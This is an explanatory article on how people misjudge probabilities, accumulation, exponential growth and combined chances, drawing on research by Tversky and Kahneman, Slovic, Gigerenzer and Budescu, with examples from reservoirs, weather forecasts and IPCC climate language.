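# How people reason about chance, complex systems and non-linear change, and what this does to public judgement of technological risk

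## What counts as an error in judging risk

Judging a risk means working out how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. People judge the risks of food, roads, medicines and power stations, mostly as laypeople, without specialist training in the subject. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested how well laypeople do this, and they have repeatedly found the same mistakes. People misread chances or combine them wrongly, lose track of quantities that accumulate, underestimate exponential growth, and look for a single cause where many causes interact. These findings matter outside psychology because the public votes on, buys and sometimes blocks technologies.

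Calling a lay judgement a mistake requires a standard for what a correct one would have been, and researchers have used several. A few basic concepts need explaining first, and one example can illustrate them all.

### A reservoir that may be polluted

Suppose a town drinks from a reservoir, and an old factory upstream may be leaking solvent. "A 30 percent chance of pollution" could mean that 36 of the last 120 monthly samples broke the legal limit, which is a frequency. It could also mean how confident an engineer is, given what she knows, that the factory is leaking now. Her number isn't based on a count of cases, because there is only one factory and it either leaks or doesn't. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists both concepts, a physical one that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks and an agent's degree of confidence, along with a third,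 the support that evidence gives to a claim. Under the standard rules, a probability lies between 0 and 1, a certainty has probability 1, and if A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). An engineer who is 30 percent sure of a leak must therefore be 70 percent sure that there is none.

The amount of solvent in the water at a given moment is a stock, and the rates at which solvent enters and leaves are flows. If 10 kilograms leak in each month and 6 leave, the stock grows by 4 kilograms a month. If the factory then mends some pipes and the leak drops to 8 kilograms a month, the stock still grows by 2 kilograms a month. It will not shrink until the leak falls below 6. Delay makes this harder to see. If solvent takes two years to seep through the ground, a clean sample today reflects the state of the factory two years ago, and solvent will keep arriving for two years after the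 factory mends its last pipe.

Fertiliser from farms upstream feeds algae in a lake. Dead algae rot and use up oxygen, mud without oxygen releases phosphorus, and the phosphorus feeds more algae. This is feedback, a loop in which a change affects its own cause. Scientists call a loop that strengthens the change "positive", but Sterman (2011), in *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World*, recommends "reinforcing", because most people take positive feedback to mean praise. A "balancing" loop weakens the change, as when a thick bloom shades the water and slows its own growth. While the reinforcing loop is stronger, the algae may grow exponentially, by a constant percentage in each period. A patch that covers 1 percent of the surface and doubles every week covers 8 percent after three weeks, 64 percent after six, and the whole surface before the end of the seventh. As the algae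 spread, oxygen may fall to the least that fish can live on, and then a little more algae kills nearly all of them. That level is a threshold, which climate researchers call a tipping point. Past it, a small further change has a large and often lasting effect.

A solvent spreads evenly through still water because its molecules jostle their neighbours at random, though none of them heads for the far shore. This process is emergent, meaning that its pattern arises from many parts interacting, with no part directing it. The pumping station that pushes water up to the houses runs a direct process, whose result we can trace to a leading part or a sequence of steps. *Commonsense conceptions of emergent processes* (Chi, 2005) draws this distinction, using the examples of dye spreading in water and blood circulating in the body. Chi thinks a precise definition of the two kinds is probably impossible,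 but the difference still matters for teaching because, Chi suggests, people seem predisposed to take every process for a direct one.

### Three standards

A town resident says that the water is fine. Her judgement could count as an error because it breaks a rule of probability, doesn't match an answer that someone can compute or observe, or differs from the experts' judgement.

Recognising a broken rule of probability takes no knowledge of reservoirs. If someone puts the chance of a leak at 30 percent and the chance of no leak at 80 percent, at least one figure is wrong, because the two must add up to 100 percent. Real violations are less obvious. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments with a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, in this case the failure of a car to start. People judged the same set of faults to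 account for about 30 percent more failures when the diagram showed it as two branches than when it showed it as one. By the addition rule, splitting a branch should not change the total.

Psychologists call a set of probability judgements coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, but a coherent set can still be absurd. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, give the example of a gambler who thinks tails becomes more likely with each consecutive head. The probabilities he assigns to all the possible sequences of tosses can be perfectly consistent. They conflict only with his presumed belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a rational judge's probabilities must also fit everything else he believes, and they admitted that no simple procedure can check for this.

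The second standard is whether the judgement matches the correct answer, which can sometimes be calculated. Tversky and Kahneman told 95 undergraduates about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked which would have more days in a year when over 60 percent of the babies born were boys. The share of boys strays further from one half in small samples, so the small hospital has more than twice as many such days. Only 21 students chose the small hospital, and 53 thought the two would be about the same.

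In other cases the answer comes from records. Slovic and colleagues had college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimate how many people die each year from each of 41 causes, and then compared the estimates with public health statistics. People had the broad order right. But they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and they thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. It is less clear that their reasoning was at fault. In the two American newspapers that the researchers checked, homicide got about three times as many articles as disease, which killed almost 100 times as many people. Someone who generalised sensibly from the newspaper would have got the answer wrong. (The influence may also run the other way, from what readers care about to what editors print.)

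The measured size of an error also depends on how the question is asked. When people estimated directly how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die, their average answer was 393. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many die; their answers were equivalent to 6 per 100,000. The true figure was about 1, so the first group's estimate was nearly 400 times too high and the second group's about 6 times too high. Any single figure for how wrong the public is should therefore be treated with some caution.

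For one-off events, the second standard can only be applied to a run of forecasts. If the engineer says there is a 30 percent chance that the factory is leaking, and it turns out to be leaking, that single result does not show that she was wrong. Weather forecasters make enough forecasts to be checked this way. When they give a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff notes in Scientific American's *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough*.

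Psychologists call agreement with observed facts correspondence. They usually class computed answers to probability puzzles under coherence, so their two labels do not quite match the division here. The pair comes from the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, summarises the argument that people look incompetent when researchers test their coherence and well adapted when researchers test their accuracy. That contrast is probably too neat, since people often do badly on accuracy tests too. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, adds that researchers came to find both notions too narrow and changed their meaning. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, report that most earlier studies found only weak links between coherence and correspondence. Their own results point to a closer tie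 among the very skilled. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, equalled or beat ordinary forecasters and students on tests of coherence.

The remaining standard, and the one people use most in public argument, is disagreement with experts. In 1987 experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked 31 environmental problems and put indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top. Opinion polls from about the same time showed that the public worried most about chemical waste and water pollution, and much less about radon (Bostrom, *Risk Perceptions*). This gap could be read as the size of the public's error. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, comes close to that reading, arguing that ordinary people make so many mistakes about risk that sensible law will follow the statistical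 evidence and not public opinion.

Where good statistics exist, a judgement that contradicts them can be called an error without appealing to experts. Expert opinion matters in its own right only where nobody can look up the answer, and in those cases experts often disagree. The official American study of reactor safety, published in 1975, gave probabilities for a core melt. Three years later, a review committee wrote that it was certain the study had understated its margins of error, but could not say by how much. The physicist John Holdren doubted that anyone could defend figures as low as one in a billion per reactor per year, because a serious mistake in so complex an analysis is far more likely than the accident. To take invented numbers, suppose an analysis puts the yearly chance of an accident at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and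 a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident if it is, the overall yearly chance is at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated figure.

Experts also make many of the errors they find in others. Slovic and colleagues cut three branches off the car diagram and asked what share of failures belonged under "all other problems". Laypeople should have raised that share from 8 percent to 47 to cover the missing branches, but they raised it only to 14. Mechanics with about 15 years' experience should have raised it from 6 percent to 44, but they stopped at about 22. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If their judgements had been independent and their confidence well founded, the chance of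 that would have been about 1 in 128. About 1 new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure, and a congressional committee blamed the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976 on its engineers' unwarranted certainty. Mellers and colleagues cite studies in which statisticians, doctors and nurses neglected base rates, which are how common something is in the relevant group before the particular evidence is considered.

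Expertise still has value. Tversky and Kahneman found that people with statistical training avoid elementary errors such as the gambler's fallacy and make mistakes only on subtler problems. Experts also judge well when they get regular, clear feedback. Mellers and colleagues give meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as examples. A chemist who has tested hundreds of reservoirs and seen the laboratory results each time deserves the same trust. But nobody has yet had that kind of feedback on a new technology, and the public and experts argue mostly about new technologies.

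People who accept the same facts need not reach the same verdict. Two residents may both put the chance of a leak at 2 percent, but only the one with a newborn buys bottled water. Fischhoff recalls in Scientific American that strong opponents of nuclear power estimated its yearly death toll as very low, which made their opposition look irrational. When researchers let people define risk for themselves, they found that the opponents were thinking about what could happen in a very bad year. Technical experts agreed with them about an ordinary year but expected less trouble over the long run. The dispute is partly about probabilities and partly about how much a catastrophe should count compared with the same number of deaths spread thinly, which measurement can't settle. Dunwoody would also judge such cases by whether a judgement serves the goals of the person who makes it.

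### How the research began

Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article in the journal *Science* shaped the work on probability. They proposed that people judge chances by a few heuristics, or mental shortcuts, based on how closely a case resembles a type, how easily examples come to mind, and what number they started from. These shortcuts usually work, but they fail in predictable ways. At Decision Research, a firm in Oregon, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein applied the idea to real hazards. Some encouragement came from executives in nuclear power and, later, genetic engineering, who called to complain that the public disliked their technology and to ask the psychologists for help. The psychologists asked people how they thought about risk, and this grew into the study of why dreaded and unfamiliar hazards seem worse than expected from their death tolls.

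In the same decade, and separately, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran experiments in which people extended exponential growth as if it were closer to a straight line. A third line of work, system dynamics, came out of engineering and management. Jay Forrester and others developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using computer models of stocks, flows, delays and feedback to explain how cities, firms and economies behave. Its practitioners later tested whether people could follow such systems unaided, and found that people mostly could not.

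Understanding climate change requires all of these skills at once. Fischhoff was working on the subject in 1979, in a US Department of Energy project that planned two decades of climate research. In 2011 Sterman combined the work on heuristics, exponential growth and system dynamics in an article addressed to the United Nations' climate science panel. He argued that highly educated people misjudge complex systems much as everyone else does, and that more facts about the climate would not correct these errors.

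His article also cites a 2010 survey that fits this diagnosis poorly, in which 81 percent of Democrats agreed that the world was warming, against 47 percent of Republicans. A general weakness with stocks and flows would affect both parties, so it cannot by itself explain the 34-point gap. Fischhoff, in Scientific American, describes several studies in which political groups disagreed more on some scientific issues the more their members knew. So an error that is easy to reproduce in a laboratory may still have little to do with what people think of a power station, a modified crop or an AI system. Separate evidence is needed to show which errors are well established and which of those change how people judge a technology.

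## Understanding a stated chance

Two people who hear the same probability of a risk often take it to describe different things, even though reading a single probability takes no calculation.

### A percentage of what

In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in the streets of Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). They offered three answers: rain in 30 percent of the region, for 30 percent of the time, or on 30 percent of the days like tomorrow. Forecasters mean the last of these, that at least a trace of rain falls on 3 out of 10 days that follow weather like today's. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this answer, but only a fifth to a third of the people in the European cities did. The Europeans preferred "30 percent of the time", and when asked for the worst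 of the three answers, they most often picked the correct one. Both wrong answers also turn a possibility into a certainty, because they imply that it will definitely rain somewhere in the region tomorrow.

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute misunderstandings of a "30% chance of rain" to a missing reference class, the set of cases that a percentage refers to. Most people understood the number and could restate it as 3 in 10, or as odds of 7 to 3 against. But nobody had told them what the 10 were, so they supplied their own answer. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

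Hearing such forecasts for years does not seem to teach people what they mean. Dutch forecasters had published rain probabilities since 1975 and Greek ones hardly used them, yet across the five cities, understanding was no better where people had been exposed to them for longer. Official explanations may have made things worse. The Dutch meteorological institute's website explained a chance of 30 to 70 percent as both "possible" and "in some places", which confuses confidence that it will rain with the area the rain will cover. Even a social scientist at the US National Weather Service who studied how the public reads forecasts was not sure how to interpret a 20 percent chance of rain, Connecticut Public (2014) reported.

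For rain, the confusion seems to do little harm. People were asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. Those who chose "days" said 56 percent on average, those who chose "time" said 54 percent and those who chose "region" said 51 percent. Confusion about what a percentage referred to mattered more to the patients of a psychiatrist who used to warn that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30 to 50 percent chance of sexual problems. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have them, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters. They became less anxious once he began to describe the risk as three to five patients in every ten.

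The share of people found to misunderstand a forecast also depends on the answers they can choose from. In a 1980 study of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, only 3 percent chose the "time" answer and 3 percent the "area" answer. Most chose a 30 percent chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area, whereas the official definition refers to any given point in it. This mistake is much subtler, and the researchers had worded that answer more fully than the cruder ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend adding a sentence that tells people rain follows in 3 of every 10 cases in which meteorologists make this forecast. Other remedies, such as drawing the cases as rows of small figures, also aim to show what the percentage refers to.

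### Words for chances

Most people prefer to give chances in words, because a number can suggest more precision than they have. But listeners interpret the same word as different numbers. In studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people took "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, tries to prevent this by giving each term a fixed range and printing a table of the ranges in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understand the terms as intended. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the IPCC meant in each. Some volunteers saw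 only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table with a click, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

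Readers took the extreme terms to mean less extreme probabilities than the IPCC intended. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70 percent, and without numbers the median for "very unlikely" was no lower than for "unlikely". Access to the table helped only a little. Putting the ranges in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of readings outside the IPCC's limits from 53 to 41 percent, though that is still high given that these readers had been shown the limits.

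The words are probably only part of the problem. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools older studies, in which people on average read "very likely" as 85 percent and "very unlikely" as 12. The first figure nearly matches the Illinois result, but the second is far below the 33 percent found there. Something in the climate sentences seems to have raised the low readings. The cause may be the subject, since people read the same word as a higher chance when the event is common or its consequences are severe. The grammar may also have contributed. To balance the terms, Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four sentences, and three became double negatives, such as a claim that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, which is evidence against the grammar explanation.

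The pull towards 50 percent also appears outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey of almost 11,000 people in 17 languages that found it in all 25 samples. *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, from the news service FERN, reports that 27 percent of people in that survey read the IPCC's terms for probability as the IPCC does, and that 40 percent did when they also saw the numbers.

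These readers may not have been mistaken, since they took the words in their ordinary sense and the IPCC had defined them more strictly. Budescu and his collaborators asked Americans what the terms mean in daily use and set new boundaries based on the answers. About 40 percent of British and Australian readings of the IPCC's sentences fell within the new boundaries, compared with 26 percent for the official ones. Redefining the words therefore helped about as much as printing the numbers. Budescu recommended doing both, but *Confident, likely, or both?*, a later analysis of three IPCC special reports, noted that the panel had not updated its framework since 2010.

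Opinions may also affect how people interpret a stated chance. The Illinois study found no consistent link with views on climate change, but *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) cites another study in which ideology and climate beliefs strongly predicted how people read the IPCC's terms.

A term can also mislead people who know what number it stands for. "Unlikely" and "a small probability" can stand for the same chance, but people tend to say "unlikely" when they doubt or disagree with something. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People who read negative wording, such as "unlikely", thought fewer scientists agreed about the outcome than people who read positive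 wording did. The IPCC's terms for low chances are negative, so readers may think most scientists reject a small but real danger of a large rise in sea level.

Readers sometimes understand a stated probability but misunderstand the event it refers to. In *Climate change challenge*, Ignon describes a study by the University of Southern California and the United Nations Foundation, in which researchers interviewed 20 Americans about eight terms from IPCC reports. Participants had the most trouble with "mitigation", which the IPCC uses to mean slowing climate change, and more than half connected it with law or insurance. They rated "abrupt change" the easiest, but were surprised to learn that an abrupt change in the climate can take centuries. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common these misunderstandings are, but they show that people can misunderstand a term they find easy,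 and printing a probability beside it would not help.

### Events that happen once

In *Pop quiz* (2014), the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg explained a 20 percent chance of rain to GBH by imagining 1,000 past days with similar weather, 200 of which were followed by rain. There is no comparable set of cases to count for the collapse of an ocean current, or for an AI catastrophe, to which some researchers have assigned probabilities. A communicator therefore cannot explain the chance of such events simply by saying which cases the percentage refers to.

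One alternative is to define the number by a bet. Under a definition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler gave in 1971, a forecaster who says there is a 30 percent chance of rain would be equally happy with three dollars for certain or ten dollars if it rains. This works for a single event, but it describes the forecaster's confidence, and a listener still has to decide whether to trust it. The forecaster's record can help, as it does with the weather. If the IPCC's "very likely" is accurate, fewer than 10 of every 100 statements with that label should turn out false, and those statements provide the reference class that the single event lacks.

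In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, the philosopher Corey Dethier (2023) points out that the IPCC calculates some likelihoods with frequentist statistics, which concern how often a method would go wrong over many repetitions, and others with Bayesian statistics, which revise a degree of belief as evidence comes in. Neither interpretation fits all the likelihoods, so Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to some method that puts its scores on a common scale. If Dethier is right, the calculation doesn't justify treating the figure as betting odds.

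Laypeople interpret such a number in terms of the classes they know. PLOS Blogs' *Nine Lessons and Carols in Communicating Climate Uncertainty*, an account of a meeting with British parliamentarians, describes a journalist who heard that the IPCC had 95 percent confidence and asked what the other 5 percent of the scientists thought. The journalist mistook a level of confidence for a share of experts, as did the pedestrians who imagined ten meteorologists voting on the rain. The IPCC had moved from 90 to 95 percent confidence that greenhouse gases caused most of the recent warming. At the meeting, the climate scientist Chris Rapley suggested it would be clearer to say that the chance of a natural cause had halved, from 10 percent to 5. The change is the same, but it sounds bigger than a rise from 90 to 95 percent.

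### Ranges and the case for waiting

Scientists often give a range instead of a single figure. For more than three decades, they estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause about 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius of warming. The IPCC narrowed that range to 2.5 to 4 degrees in 2021. Many people hear a range as an admission of ignorance. According to PLOS Blogs, "I'm not certain" is close to "I don't know". If people think the experts don't know, waiting until they do seems sensible.

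Lewandowsky, Ballard and Pancost (2015) argue in *Uncertainty as knowledge* that uncertainty can be a reason for more concern about a problem. Politicians and lobbyists who appeal to uncertainty emphasise the chance that the problem is milder than expected. It may equally be worse, and the added harm can then be greater than the harm avoided if it is milder.

Suppose that damage is the square of warming, so that each further degree does more harm than the one before. A certain 3 degrees then causes 9 units of damage. If warming will instead be either 1.5 or 4.5 degrees, with equal chances, the average is still 3 degrees, but the expected damage is

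(1.5² + 4.5²) / 2 = (2.25 + 20.25) / 2 = 11.25.

That is a quarter more than 9. Compared with a guaranteed 3 degrees, the lucky outcome saves 6.75 units and the unlucky one adds 11.25.

The argument fails when damage does not rise faster and faster with warming. If damage is proportional to warming, both cases come to 3 units and uncertainty makes no difference. If damage grows more and more slowly, like the square root of warming, the uncertain case brings slightly less damage, about 1.67 units against 1.73. If most of the damage comes at a threshold, the result depends on where the threshold lies. With nearly all the harm arriving at 4 degrees, a certain 3 degrees is safe, but the uncertain case carries an even chance of disaster. With the threshold at 2 degrees, disaster is certain at 3 degrees, and uncertainty halves the chance of it.

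The average also has to stay the same, and in practice it may not. In 2007 the IPCC raised the bottom of its range to 2 degrees, then returned it to 1.5 in its next report. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite an analysis by Freeman and others, who found that this apparent good news increases the expected risk under many reasonable assumptions. In the simple example it reduces the expected damage, from 12.125 units with equal chances of 2 and 4.5 degrees to 11.25 with equal chances of 1.5 and 4.5. Lowering the best case cannot by itself increase the expected damage, so their conclusion holds only if the wider range also makes high warming more probable.

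Where the argument works, a wide range is no reason for reassurance, though people seem inclined to treat it as one. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite research in which people interpreted probabilistic information to suit their wishes, and did so more when the range was wide. When to act also depends on the cost of acting and on how much people would learn by waiting.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

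Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to reduce public trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a figure about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One group read only the figure, such as an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Another also read a range, which for unemployment was 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

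The researchers pooled four of the experiments and expressed the changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. A numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and trust in its source by 0.03, the latter indistinguishable from zero. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in its source by 0.21. In the remaining experiment, readers of a live BBC News article saw the unemployment rate either as 3.9 percent or as an estimated 3.9 percent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range found the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much as the other readers did.

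It is sensible to trust a number slightly less after learning that it is uncertain. The larger loss of trust after the verbal statement may be sensible too, since "somewhat higher or lower" sets no limits. Less encouragingly, participants' ratings of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly when the researchers halved or doubled the range, or changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot".

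*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) cited a growing body of research showing that communicating uncertainty did not damage credibility. By 2025, Dries and colleagues described the results as mixed. They vary partly because "uncertainty" can mean several things. Giving an error range seems to do little harm, but news that scientists disagree can make a source less credible. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* reports that people told that evidence was of low or uncertain quality trusted it less and used it less in their decisions, whether or not they were given a reason for the rating.

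Dries and colleagues found that the audience's existing beliefs are another reason. They asked 601 Americans how safe they thought Covid-19 vaccines were. Each participant then read that the vaccines either were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, with or without an admission that the evidence was uncertain. The admission lowered people's trust when the evidence agreed with their beliefs and raised it when the evidence contradicted them. A second study, of 1,001 people and on extreme weather, gave the same result. An average effect near zero could therefore hide two opposite effects. Van der Bles and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern with migration figures and found none. Dries and colleagues suggest that those messages may not have been controversial enough.

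Most of these experiments measured trust right after one message, but a source's reputation also depends on what happens when the source turns out to be wrong. Dries told Undark, in *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), that in one of her studies people trusted a communicator more after a mistake if the communicator had explained the uncertainty at the start.

Much of the public never sees the admission of uncertainty, however. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues analysed more than 2 million Twitter messages about scientific findings and found that users shared the more uncertain ones less often (*Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, 2024). An experiment with invented messages gave the same result. Journalists also remove uncertainty. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that when he gives reporters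 a percentage, they turn it into "it will rain" or "it will not rain".

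## Combining chances

People who understand each of several probabilities can still combine them wrongly. They tend to overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when every step has to work, and to underestimate the chance that a machine will fail when any one of its parts could cause the failure.

### Chains of steps

Suppose the town can clean up its reservoir only if five things happen in turn. The council votes the money, a court gives inspectors access to the factory, engineers find the leak, a contractor mends it, and the repair lasts. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all five is

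0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A plan with five steps will probably fail even if each step has an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. The general rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where the last term is the chance of B if A happens. If someone estimated the five chances separately, without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded, multiplying them could give a badly wrong answer. The plan's true chance of success could be as high as 80 percent, if the same circumstances make all five steps succeed or fail together, or as low as zero, if one step or another always fails. Multi-step arguments for AI catastrophe need the same caution.

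However the steps are connected, a chain can't be more likely than any one of its steps, because each step happens every time the whole chain does. People break even this rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to say whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

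Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy and explained it by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and doesn't sound like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to the description makes it fit her better but also makes it less probable. When they left out the personality sketch and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

A plausible cause, like a resemblance, can make two events together seem more likely than one of them alone, and the effect of causes matters more for judging risks. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about floods in the following year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their answers averaged 2.2 percent. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their answers averaged 3.1 percent. A second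 experiment had 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47 percent. Nobody in either experiment saw both versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

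Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. In direct comparisons, an average of 91 percent ranked the combination of a common symptom and a rare one above the rare one itself, although two symptoms together cannot be more likely than either of them. Of the 62 doctors who answered a question about how they had read the rare symptom, 60 said they had not taken it to be the patient's only one. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke this error, and they warned that the results do not show how common it is in ordinary life.

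### Alternative routes

Suppose the factory has ten pipes, each with a 5 percent chance of bursting in a given year, and solvent escapes if any of them bursts. If the pipes fail independently, the chance that none bursts is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance of at least one burst.

The chance of a leak also depends on whether the pipes burst independently. If they could only burst all together, it would be 5 percent, and if no two could burst in the same year, it would be 50 percent. More realistically, they might share a cause of bursting, such as frost. Suppose one year in ten has a hard frost, in which each pipe has a 32 percent chance of bursting, and the chance is 2 percent in other years. Each pipe's overall chance is still 5 percent, and the chance of at least one burst falls to about 26 percent, from 40 percent for independent pipes.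 But frost makes several bursts in the same year more likely. If one pipe were the backup for another, the chance of losing both would be about 1.06 percent, compared with 0.25 percent if they failed independently.

*On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) reports an experiment, later described in Tversky and Kahneman's article on heuristics, in which people chose between a bet on a single event and a bet on several events combined. The single bet was to draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Most people preferred to bet on drawing red seven times running from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time, although that has only a 48 percent chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting red at least once in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, which has a 52 percent chance. Each mistake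 lowered the chance of winning by only about two percentage points, and the choices don't show how far off people's estimates were. But they fit Bar-Hillel's explanation that people's judgements stay too close to the chance of each component, so people overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will.

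Some people judge that "A or B" is less likely than A. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found this error very often in two studies, and their participants had not misread "or" as "one but not both". They seemed to be averaging the two chances. If A has a 60 percent chance and B has a 10 percent chance, averaging gives 35 percent, but the chance of "A or B" is at least 60 percent.

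Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied whether events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations.

### The same risk every year

A risk that returns every year is also a set of alternatives, because the harm could come this year, next year or later. If the yearly chance is p and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in n years is

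1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Cumulative risk is the chance that an event happens at least once over a given period. For a house with a 1 percent yearly chance of flooding, it is about 10 percent over 10 years, 26 percent over the 30 years of a typical mortgage, and 63 percent over a century. These figures assume that the yearly chance is known. If half the houses in a district never flood and the other half have a 2 percent yearly chance, the average yearly chance is still 1 percent, but the 30-year risk is about 23 percent for a buyer who doesn't know which kind of house she has.

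Few people voluntarily insure themselves against such risks. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency estimated that only 17 percent of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance. One possible reason is that people treat a 1 percent chance as too small to bother with. Another is that some people underestimate how that chance adds up over time. When researchers asked people to estimate cumulative flood risk, the answers formed two groups, one far too low and the other moderately too high, and people in the low group took more risks. In the Dutch river delta, many of 1,848 homeowners overestimated the chance of a flood but underestimated how high the water could rise.

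Stating the cumulative risk seems to help. In a series of online experiments, participants received money and chose in each round between paying a small premium and running a 1 percent risk of a much larger loss. More of them paid when they read the chance of a loss over many years instead of one. The difference lasted through 15 rounds, even though participants saw in each round whether a loss had occurred.

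But the long-term figure has to be large enough to worry people. Chicago Booth notes in *How Can Discount Brands Stay Discounted?* that restating a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as 1 percent over ten years might not be enough, and that insurers might do better with 18 percent over 200 years. Both figures are correct, but no homeowner will be exposed for 200 years. The experiments suggest that people partly allow for this, because a given probability persuaded them less when it covered a longer period. A period close to the time someone expects to live in the house would be easier to defend.

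### Listing the ways something could happen

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a natural cause" means the same as "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause", but people think of more cases when they read the longer description, so they tend to judge it more likely. Psychologists call this unpacking. It would explain why people blamed a set of faults for more car failures when a diagram showed the set as two branches instead of one.

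Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that unpacking can also lower an estimate, if the examples named are untypical. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", presumably because the list drew their attention to weak examples and away from heart disease and cancer. A list of ways a technology could fail may therefore make failure seem more or less likely, depending on what the list includes.

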